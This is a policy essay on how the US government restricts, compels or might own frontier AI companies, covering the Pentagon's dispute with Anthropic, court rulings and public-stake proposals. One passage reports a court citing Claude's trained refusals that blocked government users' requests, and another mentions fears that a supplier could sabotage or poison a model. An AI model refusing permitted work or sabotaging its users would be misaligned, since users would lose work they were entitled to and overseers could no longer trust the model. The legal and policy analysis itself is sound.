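The software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported Anthropic's original decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepting that the industry might need time to prepare. A few months' delay does most customers little harm, while a serious flaw in a common operating system could affect hundreds of millions of people. That supports restricting access but doesn't settle who should decide which organizations get it. A government may know which power companies foreign hackers are targeting, and it can give access to a small water utility that no AI company would think of as a customer.

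One objection is that the government's criteria for choosing users are as secret as its testing framework. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes confusion outside the administration about its trusted-partner programme. A security firm can't contest a refusal if nobody explains it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, warns that questions of access are quietly moving out of open political debate. Some secrecy is defensible because spies could use a public list of everyone with access to Mythos to choose targets. Officials could still publish the conditions for joining, the number of organisations they had turned away and a route of appeal, without naming any member.

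Secrecy also makes it harder to rule out favouritism. Anthropic was already fighting the administration over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the Fable order. An official told Axios that other models did not need the same treatment because they had not reached the level of Mythos. The later restrictions on GPT-5.6 partly support this explanation, because officials acted against a second company. But OpenAI received a request and kept about 20 customers, while Anthropic received an order that left both its models with no users. Officials may have treated Anthropic more harshly because it refused to withdraw Fable, or because they held a grudge against it.

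Companies can also be unfair when they decide who may use a model. Anthropic's launch partners included Amazon, one of its largest investors, and companies with early access can fix their own products while competitors wait. Government control is fairer only if courts and legislators can see how it works.

Foreign customers have a more practical complaint, that Washington can cut off their access to a model. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the order worked against the administration's campaign to sell American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, made a similar point to Axios. Many foreign businesses might accept falling three months behind in exchange for an open-weight model that Washington can't switch off.

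Sacks had defended the order against Fable, but by the end of June he was warning against restricting access to American models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote after the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July. CNBC reported that the model had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6.

Chinese models also have disadvantages, including the security weaknesses that CAISI found in DeepSeek's. Foreign buyers might accept a short delay if they knew about it in advance and their own defenders could get access. Anthropic's June expansion included organisations in more than 15 countries, which made sense because much of the world runs the same software. The Fable order instead treated a hospital in Seoul the same way as a Chinese intelligence agency.

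## Compelling a company by law or contract

The US government used the Fable order to stop Anthropic from serving foreign customers. Forcing a company to serve the government is harder, and most of the American laws that might allow it are decades old and were written with steel mills and ammunition plants in mind. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use one of these laws against Anthropic because the company would not let the armed forces use its models for every lawful purpose.

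### What the law already allows

| Power | What officials can do | What starts it | Use on AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (Defense Production Act) | Make a company accept an order and fill it before others | A judgement that national defence needs it | A threat against Anthropic |
| Allocation (same act) | Decide who gets materials, services or facilities | The same, plus extra findings before controlling the civilian market | None known |
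| Information demands (same act) | Require records and answers from industry | An official inquiry | The 2023 reporting duty |
| Emergency economic powers | Block or regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Limits on American investment in Chinese AI |
| Secrecy orders | Forbid an inventor to disclose an invention | A patent application | Unknown |
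| Procurement terms | Refuse to buy except on set conditions | A decision to buy | The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Keep a supplier out of government systems, even as a subcontractor | A written finding of risk | Anthropic |

The emergency powers come mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which is better suited to imposing sanctions than to controlling an American laboratory. Foreign funds hold shares in some of the leading AI companies, so a determined administration might argue that this gave it grounds to use the act. But the act exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's orders against the video app TikTok. An AI company would surely argue that the exemption also covers a model's answers.

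Secrecy orders are poorly suited to controlling AI companies. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if a defence agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. Thousands of these orders are in force. But officials can issue one only when a company applies for a patent, and AI companies protect their weights and training methods mainly by keeping them secret.

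The government needs no special statute to set procurement terms, because any buyer can name its conditions. In July 2025 Trump told agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. A company that refuses such terms loses only the contract. A supply-chain exclusion does more damage, because other contractors must also stop using the company's products in their military work.

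### The Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act, the Pentagon places roughly 300,000 priority-rated orders a year, which suppliers must fill ahead of their commercial work. Wilful refusal can bring up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The act also protects a supplier from damages if filling a rated order makes it break another contract.

How far the Defense Production Act would apply to an AI model depends on what the government ordered. If the Pentagon needed more computing capacity for Claude during a war, it could probably make Anthropic serve the military before commercial customers such as banks, which is very close to what Congress had in mind when it passed the act in 1950.

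The government's power to order the same model without the company's usage restrictions is more doubtful. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic would argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could respond that the rule is about prices and delivery, or it could rewrite the rule. No court has decided whether a usage policy counts as one of these terms.

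An order to retrain the model so that it refused fewer requests would be even harder to defend, because the same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. However, Trump used the act in 2020 to order ventilators from General Motors, a carmaker. General Motors was already preparing to build them with a partner, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if a company objected.

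Allocation might matter more for AGI than priority orders, though it gets less attention. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country. An administration could similarly try to steer chips or data-centre capacity towards one laboratory and away from others. To control the general civilian market, the president would have to find that the chips were scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs could not otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply. If a court accepted those findings, the government could largely decide who trained the biggest models without owning the models.

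However, the Defense Production Act is meant for getting things made and delivered, and it contains no obvious power to stop a company from releasing a product. The original version let the president requisition equipment and facilities, but Congress let that part expire in 1953. Most of the rest lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can order goods for the armed forces from a company and seize its plant if it refuses, in return for fair payment. The section covers "articles or materials", and it is unclear whether a court would count an AI model as either.

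### Limits on these powers

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not, because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power. Congress had passed two laws that allowed seizures, including the 1948 one, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. Courts now usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authority, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. An order to hand over model weights on the president's authority alone would probably fail, but one that followed a statute's procedures might survive.

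The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so model weights probably are too. The owner could not block a lawful seizure by refusing the money. Taking a copy of the weights for military use would cost the government far less than taking the whole company, as long as the copy didn't leak.

Free speech is a less certain limit on the government's power to compel a company. An AI company could argue that a model's behaviour expresses the company's values, so an order to change the model compels the company to speak. In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if other judges disagree, the argument seems weak for a model that only soldiers use, since the government is choosing what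 its own tools do. It would be much stronger against an order to make a public chatbot praise the president.

Employees can also quit. The Defense Production Act's priority power expressly excludes employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. So the state might compel a company to deliver its current model but still lack the people who could build the next one. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google let the contract expire. This limit would weaken if AI took over the research, because a government that held the model would need the staff less.

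### The contract and the two limits

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin wrote it after both sides had submitted evidence. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

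Claude Gov, the military's version of Claude, had looser terms of use than the public version. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained them in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal weapons without human control, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was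 not written to address. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant to offer flexibility, but an officer under attack would not want to phone a software company for permission. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nobody claims that the company tried to stop it.

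On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

The two threats can be reconciled, even though one treats Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable, because an army may badly need a product while distrusting the company that makes it. But since the limits existed only in the contract, an order under the act would have done little for the Pentagon except protect it from a claim for breach of contract. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, and Hegseth never used the act.

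### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forbidden Amazon and Google, both military contractors, to host Claude, which could have done far more damage than an order under the Defense Production Act.

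Hegseth signed the formal finding on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, and that morning Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract, writing that "we are very close here". By then OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Amodei had dismissed that agreement's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo that leaked.

Agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began dropping Claude within days. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the ban, and the company estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. But parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. By April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, and Amodei was discussing the model with senior White House officials.

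### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, Hegseth had used two separate laws.

| | The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The 2018 law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions and other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data and other manipulation |
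| Court | District court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Suspended the measures, 26 March | Left the label in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by 2–1 |

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology in his post, and nobody was on record calling Anthropic a security risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. She also found that openly insisting on a contract term is nothing like the covert sabotage that the older law addresses.

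The Pentagon's procedure was also poor. The law required Hegseth to consider milder measures, and Lin found no sign that he had. Under the Pentagon's rules, the risk assessment should have come from its under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract and one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael at first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Government lawyers then argued that the company might poison a future version, but Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could do the same. The lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all commercial dealings.

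Anthropic lost one argument, based on the steel case, that the president had no power to order every agency to drop a supplier. Lin held that the company had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president lacked the authority. She also stressed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude whenever it liked.

The appeals court gave the Pentagon much more latitude. In April it declined to suspend the label, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority in September found "ample support" for treating Claude in the Pentagon's systems as a security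 risk.

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority based part of its reasoning on restrictions inside Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. This doesn't conflict with Lin's finding that the two limits were only contractual, because a model can refuse requests as a result of its training even if its maker can no longer access it. Every leading company trains its models to refuse some requests, so this reasoning could apply to almost any of them. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's views on regulation.

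Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's action a "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling leaves contractors less sure what might count as a supply-chain risk.

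On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was apparently still pending in early December. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

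For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the bans covering the rest of the government and all commercial dealings are blocked. The Pentagon may not need a final ruling, because as of September it expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

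### Whether a supplier should have a veto

Hegseth's principle was that an elected government decides how to use its weapons, within the law, and that a supplier has no say. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends a version of this principle for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of its product, because this creates uncertainty for commanders who depend on that supplier.

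This argument has considerable merit. Nobody elected Amodei, and a different chief executive might refuse to let the army use the company's software to defend an ally. If every supplier restricted its software according to its own views on foreign policy, the armed forces would have to check many contracts before each operation.

A contract that allows the government "all lawful uses" is a weak safeguard because, in practice, the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a secret interpretation of a counter-terrorism law. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. Before that ruling, a supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses would have had little basis for objecting.

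Anthropic's claim that the law is out of date also seems right, at least for surveillance. Agencies can often buy data about people's movements without a warrant. If an analyst needs eight hours to piece together one person's week from such data, following 100 million people would take 20 million full-time analysts, so nobody needed a law against it. An AI model that did the same work cheaply would remove that practical limit without any change in the law.

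A gap in the law doesn't mean that a company should fill it. Congress could pass a law that would bind every agency and supplier, while Anthropic's contract clause covered only its own models, and the Pentagon got around it by buying from another company. Still, a company's refusal can draw attention to a gap in the law before the government has built a system that depends on that gap.

Amodei defended the limit on autonomous weapons mainly by arguing that Claude would make mistakes, and a manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about how a product fails. The Pentagon could have tested how reliable Claude was. Anthropic would have lost most of its argument if Claude had proved reliable enough, but no test could settle whether the government ought to watch its own citizens.

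How much a company's refusal matters depends on whether the government has an alternative. In May Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government can just not buy the model if it doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth had said in February that he had many other vendors to choose from. A government with several good suppliers has little need to compel or punish one that refuses. If one company's AI became far better than the rest, as in Cotra's scenario, its refusal would be a veto over national defence. The Cairo Review expects the state's attitude to harden at that point, and it's hard to see how any government could accept that veto for long.

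### Whether existing law is enough to take control of AGI

In 2025 Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argued that the US government already has enough legal power to take control of AGI once it takes the technology seriously. Officials could immediately threaten companies using laws on exporting technology with military uses, and Congress would quickly add new laws in a crisis. Herd considers outright nationalisation clumsy and doubts that it would be needed. Instead, a couple of officials might visit each leading company, say that their bosses would like to follow its progress, and mention that nobody wants to get Congress involved. He thinks a company would be foolish to fight this in court, because so many laws might apply.

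Much of this came true within about a year. Export law forced Fable 5 offline in an evening, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after a request with no legal force. The appeals court's reluctance to second-guess the Pentagon during a war also fits Herd's view that legal protections weaken in a perceived emergency. But Anthropic did challenge the Pentagon's ban in court, and it won back most of its government and commercial business, at least for now.

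Herd is not a lawyer and relied partly on AI chatbots for the legal details. The laws Herd listed mostly let officials forbid things. Officials can stop foreigners from using a model, buy it ahead of other customers, perhaps divert chips from its maker, and bar the company from government work. These powers don't clearly let them direct a training run, halt a release inside the United States, or make researchers keep working. Similarly, wartime powers were enough to build the atomic bomb, but Congress still had to pass a new law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, to put the technology under government control in peacetime.

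Fast AI progress may help the government more than any statute, because courts can take months to rule. Anthropic got its first court order 17 days after it sued, but waited more than five months for a full ruling. If AI research were running ten times faster than it does now, those months would bring over four years of progress at today's pace, and by the time a court ruled against the government, nobody would still be using the model in dispute.

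## Public ownership of AI companies

Existing law mostly lets American officials forbid companies from doing things, but a company's owner can also tell it what to do. In June 2026 Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both said that the American public should own part of the leading AI companies. Trump's officials and the industry were discussing a stake of a few per cent, while Sanders wanted half.

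### What each form of ownership allows

A share usually combines a claim on a company's profits with a vote, but lawyers can separate the two. Control depends mostly on the votes, so a cheap stake with many votes can give a government more power than an expensive stake with few.

| Form | What the government could decide at an AI company | What it could not do | American example |
|---|---|---|---|
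| Minority stake without votes | Nothing directly | Stop a release or demand a look at a model | Intel, 2025 (nearly) |
| Special share with a veto | Whether certain listed decisions go ahead | Start anything, or block a decision that is not on the list | US Steel, 2025 |
| Majority ownership | Usually who sits on the board, and so who runs the company | Ignore the other shareholders' legal rights | General Motors, 2009 |
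| Full nationalisation | Anything the company could decide | Keep staff from leaving, or control rival companies | Tennessee Electric Power, 1939 |

The US government acquired 9.9 per cent of the chip maker Intel in August 2025 by converting grants into shares at $20.47 each, according to Tom's Hardware. It took no board seat and promised to vote as the board recommended on most matters, so it gained almost no formal control. Two weeks earlier, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. Any influence he had over the company came almost entirely from the presidency rather than the shares.

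The golden share in US Steel gives the government more control, although it carries no claim on profits. The government obtained it in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The president must consent before US Steel moves its headquarters, sends production abroad or closes certain plants early. That September the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary threatened to use the share.

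A golden share in an AI company could require the president's consent before the company published a model's weights, moved them abroad or began a training run above a certain size. But the company wouldn't need consent for activities the share's drafters hadn't anticipated, which might include letting thousands of AI agents do unsupervised research. Officials would also still need inspectors, because they couldn't veto a decision they didn't know about. A financially healthy company would want something in return for granting the share. Nippon Steel needed permission to buy U.S. Steel, whereas an AI company might need federal land for data centres or approval for a foreign investor.

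Private owners also use special shares. In 2023 Anthropic described a class of stock that lets a trust with no financial interest in the company elect some, and eventually most, of its directors. In a company with this structure, a government could buy most of the ordinary shares and still be unable to elect most of the directors.

A government that owns most of a company may still choose not to run it. The US Treasury held about 61 per cent of General Motors after its bankruptcy in 2009 and promised to stay out of daily decisions. A few months earlier, when it was only a lender, the Treasury had forced out the chief executive. It sold its last shares in 2013 and lost about $11 billion. Full nationalisation removes the other shareholders, who might sue if the government made the company act against the company's financial interests.

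### Trump's "partnership with the American public"

Trump told reporters on 5 June that a public stake in AI companies could become "almost a partnership with the American public" and make people rich. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that supporters in the industry had stakes of 1 to 5 per cent in mind. Sam Altman of OpenAI had been privately suggesting a similar idea to the administration since early 2025. On 10 June Trump said he would soon meet 12 or 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public".

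On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government a 5 per cent stake. The talks were very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and OpenAI hoped that other laboratories would give up similar stakes. The shares might go into Trump accounts, tax-favoured investment accounts for children. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5 per cent was worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American, so making people rich would take many more such stakes or an enormous rise in the share price.

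The government also had no obvious legal way to carry out the plan, as *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) pointed out. Officials could convert Intel's grants into shares, but OpenAI had received nothing comparable. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* describes more than a year of talks without agreed terms, and neither side appears to have announced a deal by early December.

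No public account of the offer mentions voting or veto rights. Unless the final terms included them, the government would own part of OpenAI but gain no additional formal say over its models.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. Every AI company with yearly sales above $200 million would pay a single tax in shares. His reasons are partly about fairness, since companies trained AI on the work of tens of millions of people, and partly about power, since he said the public must be able to slow AI down (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

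*An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, a free-market research group, explains how the tax would work. A company with 100 shares would create 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. Because the tax covers every class of share, a founder who held 60 per cent of the votes would be left with 30 per cent. OpenAI's 5 per cent offer would need only about five new shares for every 100 existing ones.

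A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would also put representatives on each company's board. These representatives would have to pursue public goals such as safety, even at the company's expense, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on the boards.

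The government's directors would hold exactly half the board seats, so they could block a dangerous release by tying the vote. They would need at least one other director's support to start an expensive safety programme. The government would have more power in shareholder votes, because many small investors never vote. The bill would therefore give officials a veto over almost everything and nearly enough power to run the company, which is far more control than Trump's version would give them.

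The commission's independence is less certain. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several supposedly independent agencies while they challenged their removal. A president who could dismiss the commission's members in the same way would have great power over every large AI company in the country.

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion in shares, and that a 5 per cent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. But a company that is losing money has no profits to distribute. The fund could sell shares to pay people, but it would then lose voting power, so the goals of income and control partly conflict.

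Altman told Sanders that he wanted the public to have equity but could not support 50 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Investors have since begun to worry about a Democratic-led Congress in 2027, though Trump could still veto the bill.

### The bill that mentions nationalisation

Another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require the Energy Department to draw up options for Congress in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise". Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The options the department would have to consider include "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill would not itself nationalise anything, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that Congress is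 considering a takeover.

The bill defines superintelligence fairly broadly, as an AI that can work by itself for long periods, match or exceed people in most fields, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. Most people would use "AGI" for an AI that merely matched humans, so the department might have to prepare its options earlier than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

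The compulsory parts would matter sooner. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a federal testing programme and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. Companies that refused could not release the model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Anthropic's revenue was about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the minimum fine alone would do little to deter it.

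A government that already held the weights would have one of the main things it could gain by seizing a company. It would also become a very attractive target for spies. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### What a purchase would cost

Among the leading independent laboratories, Anthropic has the most recent market price. On 18 November 2026 it priced its first public shares at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The table compares the cost of buying Anthropic with annual US defence spending, taken here as $1 trillion.

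| Item | Amount | Years of US defence spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of Anthropic | $150 billion | 0.15 |
| All of Anthropic at the November price | $1.5 trillion | 1.5 |
| All of Anthropic at 30 per cent above that price | $1.95 trillion | 1.95 |
| Anthropic's spending commitments | $895 billion | 0.9 |
| The part of those commitments due within 12 months | $70 billion | 0.07 |

Buyers of whole companies usually pay a premium over the market price, and 30 per cent is fairly typical. Anthropic's commitments are mostly for computing power and infrastructure over many years, and a government that bought the company would become responsible for them on top of paying the purchase price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the company expects another $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments outside that total.

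Anthropic's customers would pay for some of this. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the $70 billion due within a year, and the company would also have to pay its staff. Revenue is still growing quickly, so private owners may be able to cover the payments. But a government that bought Anthropic to hold back dangerous models would reduce the income that pays for the data centres, and taxpayers would have to make up the difference.

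Most of the $1.5 trillion would pay for expected future profits, which a government that mainly wants control does not need to buy. It needs access to the weights, reliable inspectors and the power to stop a training run or a release. It could probably get all of these by law for a small fraction of the price.

Buying Anthropic would also leave OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in private hands. The $7 trillion estimate for Sanders's fund implies that the companies it covers are worth about $14 trillion. Buying half of their shares for cash would cost as much as seven years of defence spending. A tax paid in shares would move that cost to existing shareholders, who would lose about $750 billion on Anthropic alone and would argue in court that the Constitution entitles them to compensation.

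### Waiting for a crash, or taking the companies now

A government could get a better price if investors lost confidence in AI. In August 2026, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the United States take over both companies if they failed. They point out that a new model loses much of its value within months, that the best models are very similar, and that free ones are only a few months behind. The companies might therefore never make enough money for investors, even though many people find their products useful.

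Under this plan, the research side would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress. Local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Executives and investors would get no generous payoff, and researchers would have to accept civil-service pay or quit. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, though none has produced a leading frontier model.

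Several readers of Schneier's blog objected that taxpayers should not prop up a failed business, and that someone else would buy the pieces. This objection is weak against a purchase out of bankruptcy, because the old shareholders might get nothing. The other buyer could also be Google, which would then control even more of the frontier. Other readers feared what the current administration would do with the models, and the essay's promise of "democratic oversight" doesn't really address that fear.

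The crash looks less likely than it did in August. Anthropic sold its shares above its initial price range and raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026). Its spending commitments could still ruin it if growth stopped. If the essay is right that the best models are all much alike, owning two of the companies would give the public a useful service but very little control over AGI, because anyone could build the same thing elsewhere. Schneier and Sanders seem content with that, since they regard AGI as a fanciful goal.

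In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the public should take over the AI companies now, without compensation. Ackerman wrote the piece on 2 November after readers mistook an earlier column for a call to rescue the industry. Ackerman argues that a few untrustworthy men control a technology that could destroy jobs and perhaps kill everyone, and that the public's power over them is a question of sovereignty. To show the companies' attitude, Ackerman cites a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats this as a licence to kill up to 50 people, which seems unfair because a threshold for blocking a model in advance doesn't make smaller harms legal.

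The Defense Production Act, which Ackerman proposes using, has not allowed seizures since 1953, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes. Compensation was expensive for France when it nationalised banks and industrial groups in 1982, partly because the Constitutional Council had rejected the first version of the law for paying shareholders too little. Ackerman also worries about AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, but a law written for national defence would probably put the security state in charge of them. Ackerman's stated purpose is to make the American left more comfortable with the idea of public ownership, and the argument may do better at that than it would in court.

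### Selling shares to the whole world

Nationalisation by the United States would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that private companies build AGI while people, funds and governments around the world buy their shares. A company's host government would regulate it and could stop an unsafe product or training run. The government would also promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

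Nick Bostrom hopes foreign ownership of AI companies would make rivals less desperate. A Chinese official whose country owned part of the leading American company would have less reason to sabotage it and would gain if it succeeded. Bostrom suggests allowing each foreign country to own up to perhaps 20 per cent. Wealthy and powerful shareholders everywhere would then have a personal interest in opposing a seizure of the company.

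The company could issue three classes of share, each with the same kind of claim on profits:

- Class A shares would carry one vote, and anyone in the world could buy them.
- Class B shares would carry ten votes. The company might sell them only to citizens of countries that had accepted common rules for responsible AI.
- Class C shares would carry 1,000 votes, under the same restriction, and the company might give them to founders and other key parties.

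Bostrom says that these numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be widely spread. With these numbers, though, a handful of people could easily control a company owned mostly by the rest of the world. If a company issued 900 million A shares, 90 million B shares and 10 million C shares, the C shares would make up 1 per cent of the total but carry about 85 per cent of the votes, while the A shares would make up 90 per cent of the total and carry under 8 per cent of the votes.

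Bostrom also argues that open investment would be more equal than nationalisation, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. World share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else would score 0.96. But most people own no shares, so the typical person would have nothing under either arrangement. Bostrom suggests that pension funds and governments could buy shares on poorer people's behalf, but they would need the money to do so.

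A government probably could not make its promise believable, because a later Congress can repeal a law. Bostrom therefore considers stronger protections, such as keeping data centres and model weights in several countries. Foreign governments might even hold keys that together could shut down American data centres if Washington broke its word. Washington would be very unlikely to accept this for computers that its armed forces depended on, and weights stored in more countries would be easier to steal. The protections that reassure investors also weaken the state's control in an emergency, when the state would most want to use that control.

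Anthropic's share sale moved the world slightly towards Bostrom's model. The company offered 980 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, and investors in many countries can buy shares on Nasdaq. These investors have no special protection against the kind of government action that took Fable 5 offline in June.

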